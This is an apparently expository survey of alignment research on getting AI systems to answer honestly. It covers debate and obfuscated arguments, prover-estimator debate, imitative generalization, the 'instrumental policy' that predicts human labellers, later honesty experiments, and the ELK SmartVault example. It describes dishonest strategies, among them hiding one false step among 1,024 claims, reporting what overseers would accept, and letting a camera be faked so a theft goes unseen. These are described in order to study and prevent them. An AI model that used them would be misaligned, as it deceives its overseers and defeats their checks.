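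Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano added rules in response. They added cross-examination, for instance, when debaters exploited vague wording. With AI debaters, the developer would save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead. This stopped debaters from changing the meaning of a word after seeing where the argument was going.

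In the one tactic that survived all the repairs, the dishonest debater gives a long argument with a fatal mistake, designed so that neither side can find it. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and makes two claims: it has no factor below X, and it has none above X. His opponent has a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so she knows that at least one claim is false. To say which, she would have to find a factor, which is far harder. In this case she might persuade the judge that the whole approach is suspicious, but the physics arguments were harder to discredit.

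The general method for defending a false claim F is to pick a related statement A that has about an even chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false). The debater then defends each assertion with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false, and everyone's best guess is that any particular claim is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. A judge who follows a single line of the argument to the bottom has about one chance in a thousand of finding the false one.

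The judge cannot just reject arguments like this, because honest ones can look the same. Suppose a correct answer also depends on 1,024 steps, all of them sound. The dishonest opponent says there must be a flaw somewhere, though he cannot tell where. In both debates, one side says the argument is probably fine and the other says it probably isn't. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, she has only about a one in ten chance of finding the flaw in the dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and had around 30 claims after expanding less than half of each. To side with the honest debater at the end of a line of debate, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which they thought was probably too demanding.

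This undid much of the original promise of debate. The 2018 proof about PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano had extended it to a larger class, NEXP, by adding cross-examination. They had never expected real debaters to be unlimited, but they had hoped that trained debaters would have clever internal representations and could unpack just the parts the judge needed to see. They now concluded that if debaters are limited to fast computations, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, which have complete proofs of manageable length that a fast check with some randomness can confirm. The debaters could write out such a proof in full, so there would be little need for a debate.

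The physics problems also showed how inaccessible information arises. An expert may be justifiably 90 per cent sure of an answer because she has seen hundreds of similar problems, yet be unable to make a layperson equally sure with an argument the layperson can check step by step. Her concepts keep the reasoning short, but she trusts them because of her experience. Without them, the argument becomes so long that even she can no longer spot a mistake in it. Amplification has a similar problem. A question can be broken into parts that the model cannot answer, and nobody can distinguish this from a good breakdown without working through the entire tree.

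The evidence consists mainly of worked examples. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied. But a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The logical recipe does not depend on the experiments, though it requires a supply of statements that are relevant, substantial and as likely to be true as false. Barnes later thought it plausible that the recipe would fail for many claims.

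### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debate game so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One player, Alice, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. The other, Bob, only estimates the probability of each subclaim. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down further, and Bob estimates the probabilities of the new subclaims. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

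Suppose Alice dishonestly gives an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob honestly reports his uncertainty by giving each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. He also says that they are not all true, so he rejects her answer. Alice then has to bet that one of his figures is too high or too low. Nine of the ten subclaims are true, so 90 per cent is right on average and she cannot expect to gain from either bet.

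Suppose instead that Alice is honest and Bob dishonestly says her true answer is probably false. If his figures for the subclaims imply that it is true, he has contradicted himself and she wins. If he avoids this by lying about a subclaim, she pursues that one, and so on until he has to tell the truth or the human judge gives the true answer. Because the stakes rise each round, she then wins more than she has lost.

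Bob's only way to hide a large lie is to spread it over many subclaims, so that each probability he gives is only slightly wrong. Suppose Alice's answer needs ten subclaims to be true, and all ten are certain. Bob can give each a probability of 90 per cent and reject the answer, while being off by only a tenth on each. After five levels of this, the error that Alice can point to has shrunk to about one in 100,000. The proof therefore requires her argument to be ρ-stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

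An argument that needs all of its q subclaims has ρ = q, the worst case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrasted this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. To deny this conclusion, Bob must misstate the odds on some study by at least a quarter. Over five levels, this minimum error shrinks to about one in 1,000.

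The theorem has two halves, for a debate with d levels:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

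An Alice who is right half the time therefore gets about half of what an honest Alice can get. The second half of the theorem does not require stability, so the protocol does not wrongly accept unstable arguments. It rejects all of them, including the correct ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the first version's definition of stability.

The main achievement is that the number of steps Bob's strategy needs does not depend on how hard the subclaims are. But that number includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims the factor is about a billion, so q has to stay small. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly comparing his figures with the true answers, which nobody has during training, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something as good. The guarantee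 is also about averages, so a judge may still get a particular question wrong.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave a shorter account of the first version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied beneath it. She was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The question in 2020 was how to tell a long, fragile, honest argument from a dishonest one, and the new protocol rejects both. She would have liked a protocol that recognises when debaters *could* quickly find a flaw if there were one, as mathematicians can with a proof built from familiar ideas. Even such a protocol would not reach what a model knows but cannot support with an argument humans could follow. Irving agreed with her assessment. He and Brown-Cohen left open whether most real questions have stable arguments.

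In another exchange there, a reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the two players have access to the same abilities, as they would if they were copies of one model, and that a proof of this sort needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". If Alice were a stronger or very different model, the result would not hold. The theorem thus shows how to judge a debate between players with equal knowledge, but it assumes that equality, which the 2016 work on informed oversight aimed to achieve.

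### Searching and designing

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020) drew a more radical lesson from Christiano's argument. Flint imagined a world that has machine learning but never had Newton. Its scientists train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it predicts the positions of the planets far into the future. They want to know the laws behind the motion, which are presumably somewhere in the weights, so they also train the network to describe these laws, rewarding descriptions that are short and plausible. Because they have no correct description to compare with, they get a network that is good at sounding plausible.

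Flint took this as a general case against developing AI by search, in which developers try many possible systems and keep the one that scores best. People design chopsticks, aeroplanes and railways and know why they work, rather than producing sticks of every shape and grading them to find good chopsticks. Flint argued that developers have to look inside a model and see how it arrives at its answers to find out whether it is honest. He objected to Christiano's description of MIRI's approach as despair plus the hope of finding some other way to build powerful AI, because design is the normal method in most of engineering.

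Christiano agreed that design's success in other fields was a reason for hope. But in AI, search was working much better, and there was no record of competitive designs to learn from. He thought design might catch up once AI systems did the designing, and said he would turn to it himself if search looked hopeless. Until then, he saw his job as preparing for the worst by assuming that developers would keep using search.

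Commenters raised two further difficulties. One was working on an AI whose learning algorithm people would write by hand and fully understand, and still found inaccessible information a very hard problem. Once such a system has read a book, it contains things that nobody put there. Flint accepted that a designed system would also do some searching, for explanations and plans, and argued only that people should design the outer structure. Another commenter pointed out that people in ancient times predicted the positions of the stars without Newton's laws, so the network might not contain those laws. Trainers who ask a model for an explanation may not know whether it has one, and a model like BAD will produce one either way.

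### Changes from universality

Christiano kept his 2019 aim, that people should benefit from everything their AI systems know, and his worry about trusting claims only because their source has a good record. But he described much more exactly how training goes wrong. BAD is a specific policy that training could find, which matches the honest policy on every test and is probably simpler. It gives a mechanism for the worry in the Ramanujan example, that a source may be right only when someone can check. The argument also no longer needs an agent that sets out to hide something, since BAD only does what its training rewards. Christiano also added the three conditions, which explain why the problem matters even if nobody ever trains an agent to deceive.

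*Inaccessible information* drops the equation for dominance, its observer, and the ascription of beliefs to computations. Christiano replaced them with an informal distinction that depends on what the simplest model happens to do, which he admitted was hard to formalize. He also stopped treating the overseer as a separate system that must catch up with the agent. The same model now has the information about Alice and answers questions about her, and the difficulty is getting it to use that information in its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built on this arrangement in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they called their version of BAD the human simulator.

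## Training models to answer honestly: proposals of 2020 and 2021

Christiano proposed a way to reach inaccessible information in *Learning the prior* (2020), a month after describing the problem. The method relies on people to generalize from questions they can check to questions they can't. In 2021 he looked for ways to make a network answer honestly by itself.

### Searching for knowledge that people can use

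Suppose a developer has a set of questions with known answers, D, and wants answers to a different set, D*. The usual method is to train a network on D and run it on D*. Many networks fit D equally well but give different answers on D*, and the developer gets whichever one the training algorithm tends to produce. This tendency acts as a prior, a view of what is likely before seeing any data. Christiano thought it was nowhere near what a person would believe after learning from D.

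If D were small, people could study it and then answer a random sample of D*. A network could learn to imitate their answers and handle the rest of D*, where the questions would be of the same kind. But nobody can study billions of examples. Christiano's idea was to search for a text z, a few pages of background knowledge that would stand in for studying D. The search looks for the z that maximises

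log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Prior(z) is how plausible people find z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to answer y for question x if they took z to be true. The sum is over all examples in D.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained it with dog photos in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (January 2021), which gave the method its usual name. The labellers know what dogs are but can't identify every breed. In D, all the huskies happen to be on snow, while in D* some are on grass. The following numbers are invented. D has 100 photos, half of huskies and half of greyhounds. Logarithms are to base 2, so a score of −10 means a probability of about one in a thousand.

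| Instructions z | log Prior(z) | Probability given to each correct label | Sum over 100 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −10 | 0.95 | −7.4 | −17.4 |
| A husky is any dog in a photo with a mostly white lower half | −20 | 0.95 | −7.4 | −27.4 |
| A husky is a kind of dog | −1 | 0.5 | −100 | −101 |

The first two rules fit the photos equally well, so the data gives a network no reason to prefer the first. People do prefer it, because they expect the name of a breed to describe the dog and not the ground. The whole procedure has four steps:

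1. People judge how plausible various instructions are, and how likely a label is given a photo and some instructions. Developers train networks to imitate these judgements, because the search needs far more of them than people can supply.
2. The developers search for the z with the highest total. As the search moves, people supply new judgements to keep the imitations accurate.
3. People read the winning z and use it to label a random sample of photos from D*.
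4. The developers train a network to imitate these labels, and run it on the rest of D*.

A commenter worried that the imitating networks might learn facts about the data without those facts appearing in z. Christiano replied that this would not increase their reward, because they are trained only to predict what a person would say given z. A fact about huskies raises the total only if z contains it in a form that people can use. He thought the approach might make inaccessible information accessible, and said he was more optimistic than he had been a month earlier.

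The people's sense of what is plausible can settle a near tie, but enough data will outweigh it. Suppose the rule about white pixels fits slightly better and gives each correct label a probability of 0.99. It still loses over 100 photos, −21.4 to −17.4, but wins over 1,000 photos, −34.5 to −84.0.

Imitation can also fail in rare cases. Another commenter imagined a network that gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 questions. If it trains on 1,000 human answers and then handles 10,000 questions, it has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed, but considered this the ordinary robustness problem. He said that without something like z, the trainers would not even know which answers were bad.

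The hardest question is what form z should take. A text containing everything a vision network knows would be extremely long, and Barnes doubted that any text could teach people to predict how proteins fold. Christiano suggested that z could be a whole library, with two models debating each question and citing the relevant passages. Barnes also considered making z a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A note that called the snow detector a husky detector would fit D as well as the correct note, but people could reject it after seeing that the detector fires without any sign of ears, tail or fluffy coat.

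Christiano later wrote that, to be competitive, z would probably have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network, and that this might only reframe the original problem. Nobody had shown that people could use everything in such an object, and the 2021 report developed this doubt into an objection. Barnes herself called imitative generalization more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

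### Making honesty as cheap as imitation

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, published on 28 May 2021, Christiano set z aside and considered a single network that both models the world and answers questions about it. The network takes several days of video as input and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. It is trained on answers written by people who have seen the later video.

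Suppose the network predicts that someone will blackmail Alice and that the labellers will not notice. An honest model reports the blackmail, while the instrumental policy (called BAD in the 2020 post) answers as a labeller would, that nothing is wrong. Christiano expected training to produce the instrumental policy because it is probably simpler and because it also fits the labellers' mistakes, the same two reasons he gave in 2020.

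He measured simplicity in bits, and assumed that each extra bit needed to describe a model makes training half as likely to find it. In his illustration, the world model takes about a trillion bits. The honest model needs another 10,000 bits to translate the network's internal representations into English. The instrumental policy needs only 1,000 more, because it just has to locate the labeller's answer within the world model, so its description is 9,000 bits shorter than the honest model's.

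The honest model in effect has to specify English twice, once in its translation and once in its description of how people talk. Christiano wanted to train the network so that specifying the translation would leave less to specify in the description. The network would have two outputs, called heads, one that answers honestly and one that predicts the labeller.

1. The first stage of learning fixes both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
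2. The second stage fills in the rest, including the people. It accepts only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of questions that the labellers answered correctly.
3. Suppose that only one in 2^10,000 possible descriptions of people has them using English correctly. The requirement to agree excludes all the others, so the second stage costs N/2 − 10,000 bits.
4. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental policy alone.

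Christiano did not think this method could do better than a tie. To break the tie, he proposed labelling data in two ways: a quick one, in which a person simply answers, and a careful one, in which people also use camera footage, other witnesses and AI assistants. The two heads must agree on a small dataset where the quick labels are right. The first head must also fit a larger dataset that includes cases where careful labelling revealed a mistake in the quick labels. Christiano supposed that predicting the careful labels takes 2,000 bits.

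| First head | Second head | Cost beyond N, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts quick labels | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts careful labels | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Honest | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts quick labels | more than 1,000 |
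| Predicts quick labels | Any | does not fit the larger dataset |

The simplest pair that fits has an honest first head if what Christiano called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions" holds. One assumption is that the careful labels are harder to predict than the quick ones. He thought this most likely if the careful process used AI assistants as complex as the network being trained, since a network can't easily simulate others of its own size.

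Even careful labels will contain mistakes, and in a large enough dataset a few can favour the instrumental policy. Christiano proposed aiming for labels with no mistakes that the model can identify. Suppose people count the chairs in a room and miss one hidden behind a table. Their label teaches the model to repeat human errors instead of telling the truth only if the model knows about the chair and understands why the labellers missed it. Christiano suggested that the trainers compare pairs of answers and judge only when they are confident that one is better. They could also ask the model to explain where they might have gone wrong.

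Some readers doubted that "answering honestly" was well defined. One argued that there are no "real" answers, only ones that are more or less useful to people. Christiano conceded that nobody has a precise general definition, but gave the example of a model that reports "No one entered the datacenter" after an intruder has entered, taken over the drives that hold the surveillance logs and erased the evidence. Everyone would recognise that answer as wrong, and a model that imitates deceived people will give it. The reader replied that "no one" might reasonably mean "no unauthorised person". The phrase is ambiguous in that way, but the answer is wrong on either reading because an intruder is unauthorised.

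Another reader pointed out that an open question has many true answers and that choosing among them depends on what the questioner values. Christiano thought trainers could use the honest head for closed questions and let models debate which answer is better overall. He considered other difficulties more likely to make the approach fail.

### Hubinger's attacks on the two-headed model

Evan Hubinger worked through these difficulties with Christiano and published the results in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (July 2021). He set the problem up as a contest in which a defender proposes a training method and an honest model that the method should favour, and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that takes fewer bits to specify.

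Hubinger first asked whether ordinary training has the problem. A world model that includes people already contains a lot of information about language, and an honest model might reuse it. He thought this plausible, but saw two ways it could fail. If the network represents people as masses of neurons, the information about language may not be in a form that is convenient to reuse. If it represents their language together with their biases, an honest model that copies this will repeat their mistakes.

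His most damaging objection to Christiano's method is that other strict requirements can save bits in the second stage, just as requiring the heads to agree does. Such requirements save bits because few world models satisfy them. A dishonest model can, for example, require its second stage to predict one part of every training input from the other part. Very few world models can do that, so this requirement fixes most of the world model, including the part that describes how people speak. An honest model could include the same requirement, but requiring its heads to agree would then rule out almost no further world models, and so would not recover the 10,000 bits used for the translation.

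The defender can respond by requiring the heads to agree on all possible inputs, so that the requirement contains no information about the training data. But people would be wrong on many of these inputs, and an honest head should disagree with them. The defender therefore has to limit the requirement to questions that the people in the world model understand. This creates what Hubinger called the "rocks for brains" problem. If the world model describes people who understand nothing, the heads never have to agree, so the requirement is very easy to meet and saves almost no bits.

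Hubinger judged the first attack essentially fatal to the original method, and the second essentially fatal to the repaired one. He thought the approach might still work if someone could pick out a large set of basic facts without referring to the people in the world model. He remained optimistic about the wider search for training methods because so few of the possible ways to train a network had been explored.

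### The naive strategy

On 10 June Christiano published *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, which describes the simple method he had been trying to repair. A developer trains an AI to do a task, such as making money, and also to answer questions. The training answers cover only questions that people can answer reliably. The developer hopes that the AI will answer all other questions just as honestly.

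Christiano wanted any knowledge that the AI uses for its task to be available for answering questions as well, rather than an explanation of why it made a decision. For example, if the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should report the merger when asked. If it expects the merger because executives of the two companies have been talking for a month, it should report those talks too. In the 2016 proposals, the overseer had asked the agent for information about its own output.

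This method fails because of the instrumental policy, for the reasons Christiano had given in May, no matter how the developer scores the answers. He now wrote that he did not think his May algorithm had succeeded, though he was fairly optimistic that something could deal with the two causes he had identified. He also thought there were many other ways the naive method could fail.

Christiano took such a simple method seriously partly because, after seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, he had the impression that many of the optimists were relying on it. They expected some strategy to get a sufficiently capable model to report its beliefs honestly. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project, but Christiano wanted to find the simplest case in which honesty is hard before deciding that it was hard in general. He had also come to think that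 imitative generalization would sometimes need a neural network to translate a model's knowledge into words, and would then face many of the same problems.

### When the AI and the human model the world differently

In the May post, the instrumental policy added little complexity because the network already had to predict people. Three days after describing the naive strategy, Christiano published *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, in which he removes this advantage and still finds a dishonest model that may be simpler than the honest one.

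He described a person's view of the world with a set S of possible histories, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives what a camera would record in each history. The AI has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′, and its categories may be quite different. A person might think in terms of trees and whole objects, for instance, while the AI thinks in terms of small parts and divides plants up in another way. Given a recording ω, there are two ways to answer a question q:

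- IntendedAnswer: the AI works out what probably happened in its own terms. It then translates the result into human terms with a map c from S′ to S, and answers from that.
- HumanAnswer: the AI works out what a person who saw ω would believe, using P and O, and answers from that.

Suppose someone has hacked a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. Suppose also that, before watching the recording, a person thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a cat in the room and a 0.01 per cent chance of a hacked camera showing one. After watching it, the person is 99.9 per cent sure that there is a cat. The AI notices tiny irregularities in the picture and concludes that the recording is fake. IntendedAnswer reports that the camera was hacked, while HumanAnswer reports that there is a cat.

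HumanAnswer needs P and O, and IntendedAnswer needs the map c, which may be very complicated. The two-headed method would work only if c shortened the description of the human view of the world by at least as much as c itself added. Christiano doubted that it would, because people may have reached their view by looking for a simple picture that predicts what they see. A general preference for simplicity would then allow a short description of that view without c.

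Christiano separated this from an older worry, that an AI might have concepts people lack. If the AI knows about tiny machines that no human has thought of, c leaves them out. He tentatively concluded that this was not a fundamental problem, because events that people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people do understand. A person told truthfully about those consequences can act on them. But HumanAnswer gets even the consequences wrong if someone has tampered with the sensors.

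Christiano considered several repairs, one of which relies on the idea that a good translation should change little between similar situations. A perfect fake of a cat closely resembles a slightly flawed fake in which the hacking is visible. The map c sends both to "hacked camera", but HumanAnswer treats the perfect fake as a real cat and the flawed one as a hack. A developer might train against such abrupt changes, but would need to know which situations are close together inside the AI's own model, and Christiano could not see how to find out.

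Another proposed fix is to have AI helpers build better sensors until working out what people would observe is more complicated than translating honestly. Christiano suspected that a model could find a shortcut around this complexity, and he found it strange to build a sensor to discover information the model already had. Changing the reward did not look promising either. If people penalise vague answers, IntendedAnswer may score better than HumanAnswer, but a model that games the reward still scores at least as well as either and is about as simple as HumanAnswer.

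He did not arrive at an algorithm. He was not confident in his comparison of the two models' complexity, but thought the problem was real. He also thought it looked solvable without further vague assumptions about human reasoning or preferences, and he considered such problems uncommon in alignment research.

### Christiano's proposed test

Christiano's arguments all depended on which models training would favour. In July 2021, he proposed a way to collect evidence on this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. The proposal starts with a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, trained on a lot of English and French text but few translations. To predict French text, the model must have learned a good deal about French. Developers then train it to answer questions in English about French sentences, and reward accuracy on only some kinds of question.

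| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
| Model gives plausible answers | trained | trained | trained |
| Model gives accurate answers | trained | trained | tested |

The trainers act as if they can look up grammar and definitions but can't judge tone. They can still reject an obviously bad answer about tone. If they ask whether a writer is angry or sad, and the model replies that *en colère* means "angry", they know that it hasn't answered the question. If it replies that a particular word suggests sadness, they accept the answer without knowing whether it is right. After training, bilingual speakers check the answers about tone to see whether the model has learned to tell the truth or to give convincing answers regardless of whether they are true.

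Christiano used a few broad categories because he expected the real problem to have only a few. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On a third kind, careful people make mistakes that only a very thorough analysis can catch. On a fourth, people never find the right answer, so the model has to generalize to these questions without any accurate training answers for them.

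He guessed that the experiment would probably fail if the trainers did not reward plausibility, and put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50 per cent. He did not expect GPT-3 to learn the instrumental policy. He thought that a failure of honesty to carry over would challenge the most optimistic researchers and give everyone a more ordinary problem to study, while a success should make pessimists somewhat less worried. The main weakness he saw was that the text such models learn from contains many honest explanations of French but few convincing bluffs about it. A model trained to play a game like StarCraft, with no text about the game, would be a better test.

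### Later experiments

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test along these lines, looking for honest answers inside the model instead of training it to give them. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve sets of true-or-false questions. Each model answers correctly if the question contains the name Alice, and makes a systematic mistake if it contains Bob. On addition problems with Bob, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

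The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes internally. They trained it only on Alice's easiest questions, where the true answer and the model's answer are the same. It could therefore have learned to detect either one, just as a network trained on reliable human answers could learn to give the truth or to predict the human. The researchers tested the probe on Bob's hardest questions, where the two answers differ.

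The probes mostly tracked the truth. Each probe's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75 per cent of the gap. Probes on the network's middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. A separate detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95.

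These results showed that a network can retain usable information about the truth while it outputs something false. But the models had at most 12 billion parameters, and a single name, Bob, marked every context in which they gave false answers. They had learned Bob's mistakes from examples, and their training had not rewarded them for convincing a judge.

Newer experiments train the answers themselves, which is closer to what Christiano proposed. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes models trained to admit when their previous answer was false. To find out what makes this honesty carry over, the researchers picked hard exam questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70 per cent of the time, so it presumably believed that answer. Training the model to call the correct answer true and its own answer false mostly stopped the honesty from carrying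 over, while training it to call its own mistaken answer true restored much of the effect.

This fits what Christiano wrote about the hidden chair. A false label did little harm when the model shared the mistake, but a correct label that contradicted the model's belief trained it to do something other than answer honestly. This is also a problem for the naive strategy, because trainers who know only the facts can't be sure they are rewarding the model for saying what it believes.

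In other cases, honesty has not carried over at all. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports on models trained to give true or false conclusions about whether a text's author was male or female, and then tested on unrelated material, including 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese state censors. The training changed the models' behaviour on these tests in the same way whether the conclusions had been true or false.

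Christiano had also hoped that consistency checks could help where trainers don't know the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested a related idea called peer prediction, which scores models by comparing their answers with one another, without using the correct answers. Four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions, and a model about sixty times smaller served as the expert. Training on these scores recovered most of the accuracy that earlier training to deceive had removed. This is encouraging for weak overseers, but researchers could measure the recovery only on questions whose answers they already knew.

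Reading a model's internal state is still an imperfect check. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models whether they had lied in their last message and trained a probe on their internal activity as they answered yes or no. On a varied set of deceptions, the probe's median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.79 when the researchers asked instead whether the message had been honest or truthful.

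A reward can teach a model to bluff, even if a program checks the answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a way to predict before training whether a reward will do this, and a training schedule that avoids it. Its experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school mathematics. They did not test larger models or open-ended work.

None of these experiments covers the part of Christiano's real problem that involves questions people never get right. To say whether a model was honest, researchers need to know the correct answer, or at least what the model believes. They can hide answers from the trainers, as Christiano suggested, but they can't remove them from human knowledge or from the text that models learn from.

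Success on checkable questions can't settle whether a model is honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that reads weather measurements and answers questions about the weather. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't check answers about it. An agent that reports its own best estimate may behave exactly like one that predicts what its evaluators will accept, as long as the evaluators are right throughout training. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not imply that dishonesty is likely. Training may happen to favour honest models, or developers may use information about the network's internals to choose between models that behave alike.

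### From a wiser overseer to an honest model

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano was still trying to make people well enough informed to answer questions themselves, using z to supply what they had not learned. By June 2021 he wanted the network to translate its own knowledge, so the trainers no longer had to understand everything behind an answer. However, they could rely on an answer only if they had reason to think training had produced the honest model. In 2019 he had asked whether an overseer knew enough to judge an agent, and he now asked why gradient descent would find one translation rather than another.

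The new question also left out much of what alignment researchers usually discussed. Christiano noted that his examples involved no agents with plans of their own, no need for extreme reliability and no theory of human preferences, yet could still end in catastrophe. He took this as a sign that he had isolated a small part of the problem rather than just restated the whole. The hacked camera example became the starting point for the report that he, Cotra and Xu published that December. The report supersedes the June post, according to a note on that post.

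## Eliciting latent knowledge: the problem stated in December 2021

By late 2021 Christiano was running a small research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December he published a long report with Mark Xu, also of ARC, and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They developed the hacked-camera example from his June post into a research problem, which they named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They called knowledge latent when a model uses it to make predictions but does not report it.

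### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera. She can't work the building's many sensors and moving parts well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI works them for her. It chooses what to do in four steps:

1. A network called the predictor takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the video that the camera would record next if the SmartVault took those actions.
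2. People watch some of these predicted videos and rate how good they look.
3. Another model learns to predict the ratings.
4. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating.

People only have to understand the videos, so the SmartVault can use plans that no human could devise. But some plans let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and others make the camera show an old picture. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 plans stop the thief and 990 only make it look as if they did. All 1,000 get the top rating, so a system that picks one at random loses the diamond 99 times in 100.

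The owner could add cameras that watch each other, or send someone in to look. Christiano and his co-authors thought these precautions sensible but did not want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might overpower the visitor and write the visitor's report itself. They also disliked the idea of an owner having to keep adding sensors to protect her diamond from her own security system.

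They wanted to question the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond while a thief carries the real one away, some of its internal numbers must reflect the tampering. The developer therefore gives the network a second output, called the reporter, which takes a question in English and the numbers the predictor computed while making its forecast, and gives an answer. If the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

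"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers training the reporter with the naive strategy from Christiano's June post. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People answer questions about these scenes, and the developer trains the reporter on their answers.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

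To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes depend directly on which others. It also gives the probability of each node's values, given the values of the nodes it depends on. Inference means fixing the observed nodes at their observed values and computing how likely the other nodes' values are.

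The two nets need not have the same nodes. In one of the report's examples, the predictor has a node for every point in space, giving what is at that point, while a person has a single node for where the diamond is. The following version is smaller, and its nodes and numbers are invented. The predictor has three nodes:

- Material: what is on top of the pedestal.
- Source: where the picture on the video comes from.
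- Video: what the camera records.

The person's net also has a Video node. Its other nodes are Diamond, which can be "on the pedestal" or "gone", and Camera, which can be "working" or "faked".

An honest reporter, which the report calls the direct translator, uses the predictor's nodes to fill in the person's nodes. It sets Diamond to "on the pedestal" if Material is diamond, and Camera to "working" if Source is the room. It then answers the question from the person's nodes.

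The human simulator takes only the videos and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Suppose that, before seeing the outcome, a person gives a 98 per cent chance that the diamond will be safe and the camera working, a 1.98 per cent chance that the diamond will be gone and the camera working, and a 0.02 per cent chance that the diamond will be gone and the camera faked. She expects half of all fakes to have a visible flaw.

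In an ordinary robbery, a thief takes the diamond in full view. The predictor sets Material to air and Source to the room, and predicts a video of an empty pedestal. The direct translator uses these values to report that the diamond is gone. The human simulator infers the same answer from the video, because an empty pedestal fits only the second of the person's three possibilities.

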